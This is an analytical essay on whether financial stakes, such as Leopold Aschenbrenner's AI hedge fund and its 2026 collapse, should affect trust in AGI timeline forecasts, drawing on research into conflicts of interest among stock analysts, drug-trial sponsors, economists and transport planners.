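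Large American investment managers must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a quarterly list of certain holdings, on a form called a 13F. The fund's quarterly filings give the most consistent record of its growth, though not of its size:

| Date | Holdings on the 13F | What else investors or reporters learned |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $0.25 billion | About $225 million raised at the start |
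| 30 September 2025 | $4.14 billion | More than $1.5 billion under management |
| 31 December 2025 | $5.52 billion | |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.68 billion | |
| 30 June 2026 | $20.24 billion | Up 439% in six months |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.58 billion | Down 65% in three months, up 88.5% for the year so far |

The form counts an option, a right to buy or sell shares at a set price, as if the fund owned all the shares it covers. This helps explain how a fund managing about $1.5 billion could report holdings of more than $4 billion. The form also omits cash, private companies, foreign shares and short positions, which are bets that a share will fall.

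In July 2026 investors began to doubt that spending on AI data centres would pay off, and the fund's favourite shares fell sharply. Aschenbrenner had borrowed heavily to buy them. Stanciuc puts the leverage at about four to one, while Fortune (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that he had borrowed three to four dollars for each dollar of capital. When the shares fell, the banks demanded more collateral through margin calls, and a fund that cannot meet such calls has to sell. His bets against software companies lost money at the same time.

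On 24 July Aschenbrenner wrote to investors about the 439% gain and, in Hu's account, described the falling market as a rare chance to buy. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* reports that he also asked them for new money by 1 August. By 30 July he was selling most of a public portfolio of about $16 billion to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund. His fund lost 67% that month. In August the SEC sent banks subpoenas about the fund's trading, according to Fortune, though the subpoenas do not show that anyone broke the law.

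Aschenbrenner kept his private investments, including shares in Anthropic. In November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* put the Anthropic stake at about $5 billion and the fund at more than $10 billion. Citing the Financial Times, it also reported that he had talked to brokers and investors about a relaunch, with new borrowing and perhaps another fundraising round in 2027. A few days later, he told investors that the fund had stopped borrowing and was not taking new money for now. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that he still thought he might borrow again, at lower levels.

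The results for the year are consistent, because a 439% gain turns $100 into $539 and a 65% loss then leaves $189. Someone who had invested in January was still well ahead at the end of September, but someone who joined on 1 July had only $35 left of every $100.

Another figure from November is the 92% fall in the fund's reported holdings between its June and September filings, described in Beren (2026), *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*. The fall is easy to mistake for an investment loss, but much of it came from the sale to Citadel, and the fund could have sold those shares at a profit and reported the same drop.

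Accounts of the fund's peak size also differ. Some reports put it at just over $20 billion and Hu at about $24 billion, while CNBC reported $45 billion at the start of July. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the fund was growing very fast and, by Hu's account, passed $20 billion in about May. The $45 billion may also include shares bought with borrowed money. Fortune called it "capital", but if the fund had borrowed three dollars for each dollar of capital, it would have held about $180 billion of investments, nine times what it reported to the SEC in June.

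NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that assets fell from $45 billion to $10 billion, a drop of 78%, although the fund's July loss was 67%. Ignoring money that investors added or withdrew, a fund that lost 67% and ended with $10 billion would have started with about $30 billion. So investors' own money probably peaked somewhere between the two published figures. The July loss is often given as $35 billion, the difference between $45 billion and $10 billion, which may be too high.

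### How much a fund manager has to lose

The spokesperson stated a share of Aschenbrenner's net worth but not the amount. The amount matters because a manager also earns fees on other investors' money.

Take an invented fund with $1 billion from outside investors and $10 million from its manager, who has put in everything he owns. He charges the traditional 2% of assets and 20% of gains. Over one year, ignoring taxes and running costs, he and his investors would do as follows:

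| | Fund rises 50% | Fund falls 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Management fee | +$20 million | +$20 million |
| Performance fee | +$100 million | $0 |
| Manager's own $10 million | +$5 million | −$5 million |
| **Manager's total** | **+$125 million** | **+$15 million** |
| **Outside investors' total** | **+$380 million** | **−$520 million** |

The manager makes money either way, even though almost all of his money is in the fund. In the earlier formula, he has no loss L to set against the gain, so he would accept the bet at any probability. For a young manager with modest savings, investing "almost all of his net worth" is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, and starting a fund can be one of the safest ways to bet on AGI.

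This manager has more to lose after a good year. If he leaves his winnings in the fund, he begins the second year with $135 million of his own at risk. If the fund then falls by 67%, he loses about $90 million and collects less than $30 million in fees. He would feel that loss, so keeping his wealth in the fund was a more meaningful commitment by October 2025, after its early gains, than at the launch. Even so, over the two years his $10 million grows to about $72 million, while his investors' $1 billion shrinks to about $430 million.

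Real managers have other things to lose. Many funds cannot charge performance fees again until investors have recovered their losses, and a fund's collapse can end its manager's career. The damage to Aschenbrenner's career seems to have been fairly mild, since he was discussing a relaunch less than four months after the sale to Citadel.

The way Aschenbrenner ran the fund is evidence of his sincerity, but only modest evidence. A manager who only wanted fees could have bought a dull mix of technology shares and collected 2% a year for as long as investors stayed. Aschenbrenner instead concentrated the portfolio and borrowed to enlarge it, which The Free Press compared to "going full Kelly", Wall Street slang for seeking the highest possible return with no regard for the risk of loss. But a manager who takes a fifth of the gains and none of his investors' losses also has a financial reason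 to take large risks.

This argument fits Altman and Amodei less well. Altman had almost no OpenAI equity, so he had no large personal bet to serve as evidence of his sincerity. Amodei received his shares as a founder of Anthropic. They are consistent with a sincere belief in powerful AI, but he did not have to buy them at a price that only a believer would pay.

### Why the fund's results do not test the date

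The fund's early gains and its collapse are both weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2027. Many people concluded from the gains that Aschenbrenner had been right about AI, and the collapse made it easy to conclude that he had been wrong.

The fund was mostly a bet that technology companies would keep buying more computing power. Its chip, storage, power and data-centre shares belonged to different industries, but Hu points out that they all depended on this spending. Fortune described the strategy similarly in March 2026, as a bet on electricity and computing power. Companies might keep spending for a decade without building AGI, or researchers might build it with much more efficient methods and so reduce the demand for chips.

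Borrowing makes the results even less informative. With four dollars of shares for every dollar of investors' money, a 17% fall in the shares loses two-thirds of that money. Price swings of that size are common and can reverse quickly. Some of the fund's shares recovered soon after Aschenbrenner had to sell, according to The Decoder. An investor with the same opinions and no debt would have taken a smaller loss in July and kept the shares.

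At times the fund also seems to have bet against the companies most closely associated with AI. At the end of March 2026 it reported put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on about $8.5 billion of chip shares, including $1.57 billion on Nvidia by Hedge Fund Alpha's count. The puts made up more than 60% of the $13.68 billion in holdings on that quarter's 13F, so the total is a poor measure of his optimism. BitcoinMiningStock cautioned that the form leaves out the options' prices and expiry dates, and any puts the fund had sold, so it cannot show whether he expected chip shares to fall. He may have been insuring other positions.

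By November 2026 his view of Nvidia was clearer. The letter that predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 also expected Nvidia to lose value. In early 2023 he had backed his belief in AGI by borrowing to buy Nvidia, and less than four years later he held at least as strong a belief and expected the same company to decline. If one forecast can justify opposite trades, the profit or loss on those trades cannot settle whether the forecast is right. (The essay's own predictions are a better test, and many of them have dates.)

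The November letter is also weak evidence of sincerity. Aschenbrenner kept an early date for AGI after a humiliating loss, as a sincere believer would. But a manager who owned billions of dollars of Anthropic shares and might soon raise more money would have had reason to write the same thing.

Even complete proof that a forecaster is sincere would not show that the forecast is accurate. His letter of 24 July is an example. Even if he had nearly everything he owned in the fund and honestly thought the market had given investors a rare opportunity, he was forced to sell within a week. He may have had a less innocent reason for writing, since a fund facing margin calls needs cash, but sincerity would not have made his advice any better.

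The same applies to the reader who gave AGI a 20% chance of being near and moved to 53% after hearing a researcher with nothing to sell. Suppose that reader hears instead from an enthusiast who always says what he thinks. If AGI were near, there would be a 90% chance of him saying so, but he is so easily convinced that there would be a 60% chance of him saying so even if it were not. His announcement should raise the reader's estimate only to 27%, not much more than the 22% after the executive's sales pitch. Learning that he turned down a million dollars would make the reader surer of his honesty, but would not show that he was harder to convince.

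## The view that the argument should be judged and the motive ignored

A forecast can be right or wrong whether its author is sincere or selling something, so readers might do better to ignore the motive and judge the argument. On this view, Aschenbrenner's fund makes his forecast neither more nor less credible. This approach is also practical, because readers can check an argument but mostly have to guess at a motive.

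### When the origin of a claim matters

Logicians call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. If the objection is that the claim suits the speaker's interests, they call it a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose own studies find that pollution from their factories is within the law. That result is convenient for them, but it may still be correct.

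Guessing at motives is easy because people can find one for almost any forecast. A chief executive who gives an early date for AGI may be trying to raise money, and one who gives a late date may be trying to keep regulators calm. In a 2025 discussion on an effective altruism forum, one user pointed out that OpenAI expected revenue of only $100 billion to $120 billion in 2029, which seemed low for a company about to build AGI. The article under discussion had treated AGI by about 2030 as a serious possibility, and its author suspected that OpenAI had picked a figure investors would believe. Another user asked whether OpenAI was therefore telling the truth when it said AGI was near and lying when it said the opposite. The author replied that he didn't especially trust the company on either point, and nobody in the discussion could establish which statements were sincere.

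The philosopher Kevin Klement notes in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) that people often do not know what caused even their own beliefs. He also explains why a bad origin rarely shows that a belief is false. It would do so only if the belief came from a process that produces more errors than truths, and such processes are rare. Wishful thinking is merely unreliable, like asking a magic eight-ball, which still gives the right answer half the time. A politician's position on gun control may be right even if she adopted it to win votes, and it may be wrong even if she lost campaign donations over it, though we might admire her for that.

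The eight-ball example needs adjusting for AGI. An eight-ball that answers yes or no at random is right half the time overall, but its yes is only as likely to be right as the claim already was. If a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by some date, a yes has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the reader should stay at 20%. Readers who ignore a worthless source keep their earlier estimate, which for an unlikely claim still means disbelieving it.

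Who makes a claim matters most when the speaker gives no argument for it. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer's strength, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard if a child fires it. (The wording is Samuel Johnson's paraphrase, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Making Cases* (2018).) Altman's "few thousand days" forecast is mostly testimony, because he did not show how he arrived at the number. Readers have to decide how far to trust him, and his financial stake is relevant to that.

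Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008) proposes a similar rule, under which technical arguments take priority where they exist, and suspect motives count against speakers who can offer only their own authority. His example is the chemist Kekulé, who first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream. Nobody needs to trust the dream now, because experiments have confirmed the structure. No experiment can confirm an AGI forecast before its date arrives, so accepting even a well-argued forecast takes more trust than accepting the structure of benzene.

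### Sorting the steps of *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's essay is a good test case for this rule because he showed so much of his reasoning. Most of it is in the first chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he wrote that his claim "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". That is true of some steps, but others require the reader to share his judgement or take somebody's word.

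| Step | Support in the chapter | Does the author's stake matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training has grown enormously | Public estimates | No |
| Models' test scores have risen fast | Published results | Only for the choice of tests |
| Training becomes about three times as efficient each year | Good data for image recognition, thinner data for language models | A little |
| The next jump in computing will turn a "high-schooler" into an expert | A comparison with school ages | Yes, for readers who adopt his judgement |
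| Tools and thinking time will turn a chatbot into a colleague | Past gains and an analogy with a board game | Yes, for readers who adopt his judgement |
| Companies will get past the shortage of training data | Insiders' optimism, rumours and an analogy with how people study | Yes |

Computing power is the easiest to check. Aschenbrenner used estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that publishes its figures. Epoch estimated that training GPT-2 took about 4 × 10²¹ calculations and training GPT-4 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He described the increase as roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times, but dividing the figures gives 2,000 to 10,000, so his lower number is slightly high. A reader can find this discrepancy without knowing that he had a fund.

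His projection is harder to reproduce. He expected computing power and training efficiency each to grow about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Together, that is 10-fold growth a year and 10,000-fold over four years, a tenth of the 100,000-fold growth he forecast. Counting the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 gives about 60,000-fold. The other way to reach his figure is to assume that someone builds a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called this plausible and said Microsoft and OpenAI were rumoured to be working on one.

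The test scores are also public. On MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, the best models' scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 50% by mid-2022 and over 90% by the time Aschenbrenner wrote. The efficiency trend is harder to confirm because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods. He partly inferred it from falling prices, but a company can also cut prices by accepting a smaller profit.

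None of these figures shows what another 100,000-fold increase would bring. The lines on Aschenbrenner's graph measure computing power, and he added the school ages beside them as labels. Marcus attacked those labels the day after the essay came out, and Aschenbrenner himself called such comparisons "difficult and flawed". One blogger who graded the essay claim by claim in 2024 gave an 85% chance that the lines would stay straight for a while. He gave only about a 50% chance that the added computing power would produce roughly the abilities Aschenbrenner expected, and said he had very little confidence in that number.

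The same applies to "unhobbling", Aschenbrenner's term for removing limits on what a trained model can do, for example by giving it tools or more time to think. Past gains are measurable. The evaluation group METR found that better training and tools raised the same underlying GPT-4 model's score on one set of tasks from 5% to nearly 40%. But to estimate the value of much longer thinking time, Aschenbrenner borrowed a ratio from programs that play the board game Hex, and whether that ratio applies to office work is a matter of opinion.

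Aschenbrenner's argument depends on trust most clearly where it deals with the shortage of data. He acknowledged that models had already trained on much of the internet and that there was "a very real chance things stall out". His grounds for optimism included rumours about the companies' research, results that he said were proprietary, and the confidence of insiders. He quoted one insider, Amodei, who had said on a podcast, "My guess is that this will not be a blocker". So one of the weakest points in the argument rests partly on the word of someone whose company needed that guess to be right. Aschenbrenner also gave reasons that readers can assess without trusting insiders. For example, he noted that a student learns more from a textbook by working through problems than by skimming it.

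A discount belongs on steps like this one. Suppose a reader gives a 90% chance that the growth in computing continues, a 50% chance that this growth is enough for AGI if data does not run out, and an 80% chance that the companies solve the data problem, mainly because insiders say they will. Multiplying these gives a forecast of 36%. If the reader then gives the insiders' assurances little weight and lowers the last figure to 60%, the forecast falls to 27%. Halving the whole forecast because of the fund would give 18%, but this would also discount Epoch AI's estimates, which have nothing to do with the fund.

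An author's expressed confidence is also testimony. In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", said that "we are on course" for it, and warned that the error bars were large. A reader cannot tell from the figures which of these statements to believe.

### Sceptics have stakes too

Some people with no stake in AI also predicted that AGI would arrive soon, and people with a stake doubted such predictions. Marcus writes books and a newsletter about the failings of AI, and Zitron charges readers for many of his posts. Narayanan and Kapoor published the book *AI Snake Oil* three months before advising people not to defer to insiders. Royalties are small compared with a founder's shares in Anthropic, but a writer known for scepticism would also lose some reputation by abandoning it.

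The sceptic with the most money involved is probably Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist. He has long argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, will not reach human-level intelligence. In December 2025, less than a month after LeCun announced that he was leaving Meta, Fortune reported that he was in talks to raise money for a new company at a valuation of about $3.5 billion (Smith, 2025). The company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, builds "world models", systems meant to understand physics, remember and plan. It raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, which also sells chips to the companies that LeCun thinks are taking the wrong approach.

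Cyprus Mail's *Former Meta AI chief raises $1 billion to move beyond LLMs* (2026) said the funding made AMI a test of LeCun's belief that language models fall short. EDB Singapore's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup* reports that he has also promoted AMI's systems as "safer and, in a way, more controllable". If Altman's optimism is a sales pitch because OpenAI needs investors, then LeCun's pessimism about language models is now a sales pitch too, because AMI also needs them.

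LeCun's defenders can point to the order of events, as Aschenbrenner's did. LeCun was making the same criticism in 2022, when he worked for Meta, which built language models itself. That looks like selection, since he held the belief before he founded a company on it. A reader who accepts this defence for one man should accept it for the other.

LeCun's financial stake still does not show whether he is right, but people could test one of his claims directly. In 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered the question correctly within a year. LeCun's supporters reply that one right answer is not reliable understanding, which is a fair point, and people can test it with more questions without knowing what he owned.

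### Asking the car industry about cars

The forum discussion about OpenAI's revenue began with a reader's complaint about the article's opening, which cited the increasingly early dates that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were giving for AGI. The reader called this a weak start because such people are "outrageously motivated" to give short timelines, and said nobody listens very seriously to cryptocurrency executives on the future of cryptocurrency or tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco. Someone else replied that people might have listened if the tobacco executives had said their products were very harmful, and the first reader agreed.

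The article's author answered that the question concerned what a technology could do, not its harm. He wrote that "asking the auto industry seems like a reasonable move" for finding out how fast cars will be in five years. Another user objected that carmakers would exaggerate too, in the hope of subsidies and favourable policy. The author said he would neither fully defer to them nor ignore them, and that his case did not depend on the executives. The first reader would still not count a car company's chief executive as a serious source, but would listen to its technicians, especially off the record.

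The author's carmaker example fits some forecasts better than others. Speed is easy to measure, and customers would soon complain if a carmaker promised 200 miles an hour and delivered 150. Forecasts of next year's test scores are also easy to check, and he did say that AI companies were most worth listening to about specific abilities expected within two or three years. Predicting when AGI will arrive is more like the overoptimistic forecasts of self-driving cars that Narayanan and his co-authors cited.

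Another commenter asked why the article quoted the executives if it did not rely on them. This is a good question, because readers may remember three famous names and their predicted dates long after they forget the charts. The author also said in the comments that his own investments were heavily exposed to short timelines. This gives readers a reason to ask which charts he left out, though not to distrust the ones he included.

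### What checking cannot catch

An argument can mislead even if every step in it is correct. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined a drug company scientist who works hard to show that a new drug does not cause one particular side effect. The work is honest and the result is true, but because the company wanted to prove the drug safe, almost all the thinking went into that side effect and nobody looked for others. The commenter's rule was to heavily discount any argument from people who will make money if it persuades, however good the evidence.

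Omissions can have a large effect. Suppose there are ten facts about whether AGI is near, five that each double the odds and five that each halve them. A reader who starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and hears only the five favourable facts should move to odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. Hearing all ten would have left the reader at 20%. Checking the five facts would not reveal the omission, because they are all true.

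This weakens the division between testimony and argument. Readers can check the steps an author gives, but they usually have to trust that he has not left out others that matter, and his financial stake bears on whether they should. Aschenbrenner's essay is better than many in this respect, since he raised the data problem himself. His choice of tests is more open to criticism, because he gave most space to those on which scores were rising fast. Kannegieter, by contrast, picked a set of puzzles on which the best model scored about half as well as people. Someone who read only one of them could verify every score and still get a lopsided picture.

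Many readers cannot check the steps either. Few people will work through 165 pages on chips, power stations and training methods, although one forum user had Claude do much of the checking in *How did Leo do?* (2026). Claude's maker also has a stake in the answer. Readers who don't check a technical argument treat it much like testimony, because they trust the author to have done it properly. Philosophers disagree about when that is reasonable. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that reductionists deny that testimony has authority of its own and look for support in other sources, such as observation and inference. A reader who takes that view and knows nothing about Aschenbrenner except that he runs an AI fund has little basis for trusting his argument.

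The usual reply is that readers can consult interested authors on both sides. LeCun and Altman each have an incentive to look for the facts the other would rather leave out. In the example with ten facts, a reader who hears five from each returns to 20% without working out what either man really believes. Courts rely on the same idea when they let each side call its own witnesses.

Judging the argument alone works less well when one side has more information than the other. AI companies can test models they have not released, and outside sceptics cannot, even if this puts insiders only a few months ahead. If a company keeps a disappointing result to itself, the result will not appear in its chief executive's essay, and sceptics will not know to ask about it.

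## Whether conflicts of interest bias forecasts in finance, medicine and public works

Readers cannot see what an insider has left out of a forecast, but they can look at how people in similar positions have judged things in other fields. Stock analysts, company managers, drug companies, economists and transport planners have made many thousands of forecasts and judgements that somebody later checked. In some cases, people with and without a stake judged the same company at about the same time, so differences between companies cannot explain a consistent gap between their judgements.

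Later events can also show which group's forecasts were less accurate. But selection affects who ends up in each group in these fields too, so honest forecasters may have produced some of the same gaps.

### Analysts whose banks sold the shares

Investment banks earn fees by underwriting share sales, which means finding buyers for a company's new shares. They usually also employ analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and advise investors to buy or sell. An analyst who tells investors to sell a client's shares may cost the bank its next fee. A Morgan Stanley memo reported in 1992 described a policy: "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, quote the memo and add that analysts who helped to win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four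 times as large as those who did not.

The cleanest comparison is in Lin and McNichols (1998), *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*. They started with 2,400 sales of new shares by listed American companies between 1989 and 1994. Where they could, they paired the lead bank analyst's last forecast before the sale with a forecast for the same company by an analyst whose bank had no underwriting tie to it. The two forecasts had to be made within 60 days of each other, or within a year for forecasts of long-range growth.

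| Forecast | Pairs | Lead bank's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 775 | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the share price | 745 | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Earnings growth rate over five years | 467 | 21.29% | 20.73% |
| Recommendation, from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell) | 436 | 1.74 | 2.10 |

The gaps in the two earnings forecasts are no larger than chance would produce, and the gap in growth forecasts is small and only just detectable. But the gap in recommendations is large. The lead banks' analysts said "buy" or "strong buy" 80% of the time, compared with 61% for the others, and "sell" or "strong sell" less than 1% of the time, compared with about 6%.

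Lin and McNichols suggest that analysts distort what investors will find hardest to check. A company publishes its earnings every year, whereas a growth forecast takes five years to test and a recommendation often has no time limit. Vagueness may also matter more than the length of the wait. In their data, the gap in growth forecasts, which can eventually be marked right or wrong, is about 0.04 standard deviations, while the gap in recommendations is more than a third of a standard deviation. Growth rates vary a lot between companies, which makes the first figure look smaller, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

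Selection could produce the same table. If a company hires the bank whose analyst likes it best, that analyst will be more favourable than others without any pressure, and they may well disagree more about the company's long-term prospects than about next year's earnings. Three years before a share sale, the lead bank's analysts were already more favourable by 0.20 points on the five-point scale. The gap grew to 0.52 points in the six months before the sale and was back to 0.21 three years afterwards. This timing fits both explanations, because analysts who wanted to please a client would be most generous around the sale, and companies would also tend to choose a bank when its analyst was keenest. The early gap could also have either cause, since lead banks usually kept their clients from one sale to the next and some of these analysts may already have had a client to please.

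Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991, and found that the underwriters' advice on these shares was much worse than other banks' advice. Analysts made 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 of them at the lead underwriter and 102 at other banks. Over the following year, the underwriters' picks did 5.3% worse on average than shares in companies of similar size, and the other banks' picks did 13.1% better. Controlling for company size, industry and timing reduced the difference from 18.4 percentage points to 15.5. Other analysts tended to recommend shares that had just risen, whereas the underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had just fallen, as you would expect if some of them were trying to prop up the price.

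A few incompetent banks cannot explain the result, since 12 of the 14 main banks did worse with their own clients than with other banks' clients. But the way companies choose banks might explain it. Suppose five banks honestly value a new company at $16, $18, $20, $22 and $24 a share, and $20 is correct. The company hires the bank with the $24 valuation, and that bank's analyst sincerely tells investors to buy at $21. If every company chooses this way, every bank will do worst with its own clients. Economists call this the winner's curse, and Michaely and Womack accept that they cannot rule it out with their data. They asked finance professionals which explanation they believed, and 23 of the 26 who replied chose the conflict of interest, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers carry some weight because they went against the bankers' own interest, but the bankers had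 no better view of other people's motives than anyone else did.

The finding about returns is also less secure than the finding about optimism. Lin and McNichols found no difference between the returns that followed the two groups' recommendations. They studied companies that were already on the market and stopped measuring when an analyst changed the recommendation, whereas Michaely and Womack followed each share for a fixed period. Lin and McNichols thought the underwriters' better access to information might have made up for their bias. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that conflicted research helped investors, because banks could use it to signal good inside news that they risked being sued for putting in a prospectus. If that were the main effect, the shares that underwriters recommended after initial public offerings should have done better than those recommended by other analysts,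 but they did much worse.

### Analysts who were too optimistic and too pessimistic at once

*Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2009) separates sincere optimism from strategy by comparing analysts' share recommendations with their earnings forecasts. Managers like analysts to recommend their shares, but they prefer earnings forecasts that are slightly too low, because investors reward a company that beats its forecast. An analyst who wants to please a client should therefore make recommendations that are too favourable and earnings forecasts that are too low, while a sincerely optimistic analyst should be too favourable in both.

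They examined about 460,000 earnings forecasts, along with analysts' recommendations, from 1994 to 2002. For companies that had recently sold shares, analysts at the underwriting banks gave an average recommendation of 4.02, where 5 means "strong buy", compared with 3.87 from other analysts. Yet the underwriters' analysts forecast earnings about 7 cents a share lower than the others did. The more an individual underwriter's analyst exceeded the average recommendation for a share, the further that analyst's earnings forecast tended to fall below the average. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern. The underwriters' analysts also waited 81 days longer than others before downgrading a "strong buy".

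This is the best evidence in any of these fields that a stake influences what people say. An honest analyst might expect a poor year and still think the shares are cheap, but there is no obvious reason for that combination to be common only among analysts whose banks have a client to please. The result also shows that the same stake can raise one kind of forecast and lower another. The forum user who thought OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2029 was strangely low for a company about to build AGI had noticed a similar combination, in which a bold claim about AGI attracts investors and a modest revenue target is easy to beat.

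Other findings complicate the picture:

- *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* found that underwriters' analysts were too optimistic about earnings as well as in their recommendations. The safety of short-range forecasts may therefore depend on the country and on what managers there want.
- Cowen, Groysberg and Healy, whose 2006 study Malmendier and Shanthikumar summarise, compared analysts' employers by how they made their money. They concluded that the wish to generate trading commissions caused the optimism, and that underwriting did not.
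- Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, point out that a bank with no ties to a company may still hope to win its business. If so, "unaffiliated" analysts have a milder conflict of their own, and comparing the two groups understates the effect.

Employers don't seem to punish analysts for speaking in two tongues. In *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, Li and Xing (2019) found that analysts who did so made less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned but were more likely to keep their position or avoid demotion. What analysts say in private may be more useful. In *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say “Buy” While Whispering “Sell”?*, Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2024) describe earlier research in which analysts made over-optimistic public recommendations while passing useful information to fund managers they knew. The forum user who would rather hear from a car company's technicians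 off the record was drawing the same distinction between public and private statements.

### Managers forecasting their own earnings

Managers also publish forecasts of their own companies' earnings. They issue the first one about 190 days before the end of the year, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. No disinterested person makes the same forecast from the same information, so researchers compare managers whose incentives differ. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, Rogers and Stocken (2005) examined four sources of incentive: the risk of lawsuits, managers' own trading in the shares, financial distress, and how few competitors the company had.

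Managers can have incentives to forecast too high or too low. A manager whose company is close to collapse has reason to sound optimistic, while one about to buy shares gains from sounding pessimistic. Rogers and Stocken found that managers biased their forecasts to suit their incentives mainly when investors would have had trouble detecting it.

This result is harder to explain by selection. Optimists may well rise to the top of companies, but an honest optimist has no reason to become more careful when investors are better able to check. Sincere wishful thinking remains a possible innocent explanation, because when earnings are hard to predict, there is more room for it and investors have more trouble checking forecasts. AGI is an extreme case of this, because no forecast of it is easy to check in advance.

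### Drug trials with company money

Researchers who run a clinical trial make a judgement on which a sponsor's money depends, though it is not a forecast. Other researchers often test the same treatments, so their results can be compared. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is the most thorough review of such comparisons. Published by Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, it combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Lisa Bero, its senior author, told the Sydney Morning Herald (2017) that sponsored drug studies were about 30% more likely to reach results and conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. At that rate, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 65 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

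Selection could explain much of this difference. A company drops most drugs that look useless before it pays for a large trial, so the drugs it does test should succeed more often. Companies can also get a favourable result without falsifying anything, for example by testing a new drug against a weak rival or by publishing only the trials that went well. Lundh and colleagues found that standard checks for poor methods did not explain the difference, so checking each trial for the usual flaws would not have revealed the problem.

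If companies only backed good drugs, that could explain good results in the trials they sponsor, but not conclusions more favorable than those results. In the six papers that examined this, results and conclusions agreed 17% less often in sponsored studies (95% confidence interval 2% to 30%). Using a different method, *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* similarly found that commercially funded trials had more positive conclusions, and that neither the size of the treatment's effect nor its side effects accounted for the difference.

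The review shows that sponsored studies favour the product more often, but not how much they exaggerate its benefits. Nineteen of the papers reported how large the treatments' benefits were, but according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, they varied too much in their results and reporting for the reviewers to combine their findings.

As with the stock analysts, bias shows more clearly in the verdict than in the number behind it. Aschenbrenner's essay has a similar structure, since it uses public figures for computing power to support the verdict "strikingly plausible".

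### Economists who profit from attention

A stake can also distort forecasts in different directions. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models economists who have the same information and beliefs, and whose employers reward them partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity that comes from being the one who got it right.

In a simplified version, twelve economists all know that growth next year has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 2% and a 25% chance of being 3%. Those who name the right figure split the publicity equally. If all twelve say 2%, each has a 50% chance of getting a twelfth of the publicity, an expected share of about 4%. An economist who switches to 3% has a 25% chance of getting all of it. So some will switch, until three say 1%, six say 2% and three say 3%, which means half of them publish a figure they don't think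 is the most likely. Each can then expect a twelfth of the publicity on average, and nobody gains by switching again.

Laster and colleagues tested the model on 20 years of American growth forecasts from a newsletter, Blue Chip Economic Indicators. The average of all the forecasts was more accurate than almost any individual forecaster's. An economist who cared only about accuracy could have copied the average, yet many strayed far from it year after year. How far they strayed depended on the industry they worked in, roughly as the model predicted.

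People with unusual opinions may prefer to work for employers who like attention, and some of the odd forecasting behaviour may have nothing to do with incentives. *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* examined a different pattern, in which individual forecasters revise their numbers too much in response to news while the average forecast changes too little. The same pattern appeared among people who did not describe themselves as professional forecasters, and who presumably had less to gain from a reputation for forecasting.

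In the model, early and late errors can cancel out, so the group as a whole shows no forecast bias even though many members misreport their beliefs. For AGI, this means a desire for attention could lead someone to forecast "2027" or "never", and the loudest people on either side are likely to give more extreme forecasts than they privately believe. It also suggests treating famous forecasts with some caution, because newspapers have little reason to quote someone who agrees with the average.

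### Bridges, railways and the word "lying"

The harshest verdict on interested forecasters comes from public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. About 86% of the projects cost more than their planners had estimated. Roads ran over by 20% on average, and bridges and tunnels by 34%. If the errors were random, about as many projects should have come in under the estimate as over it, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying".

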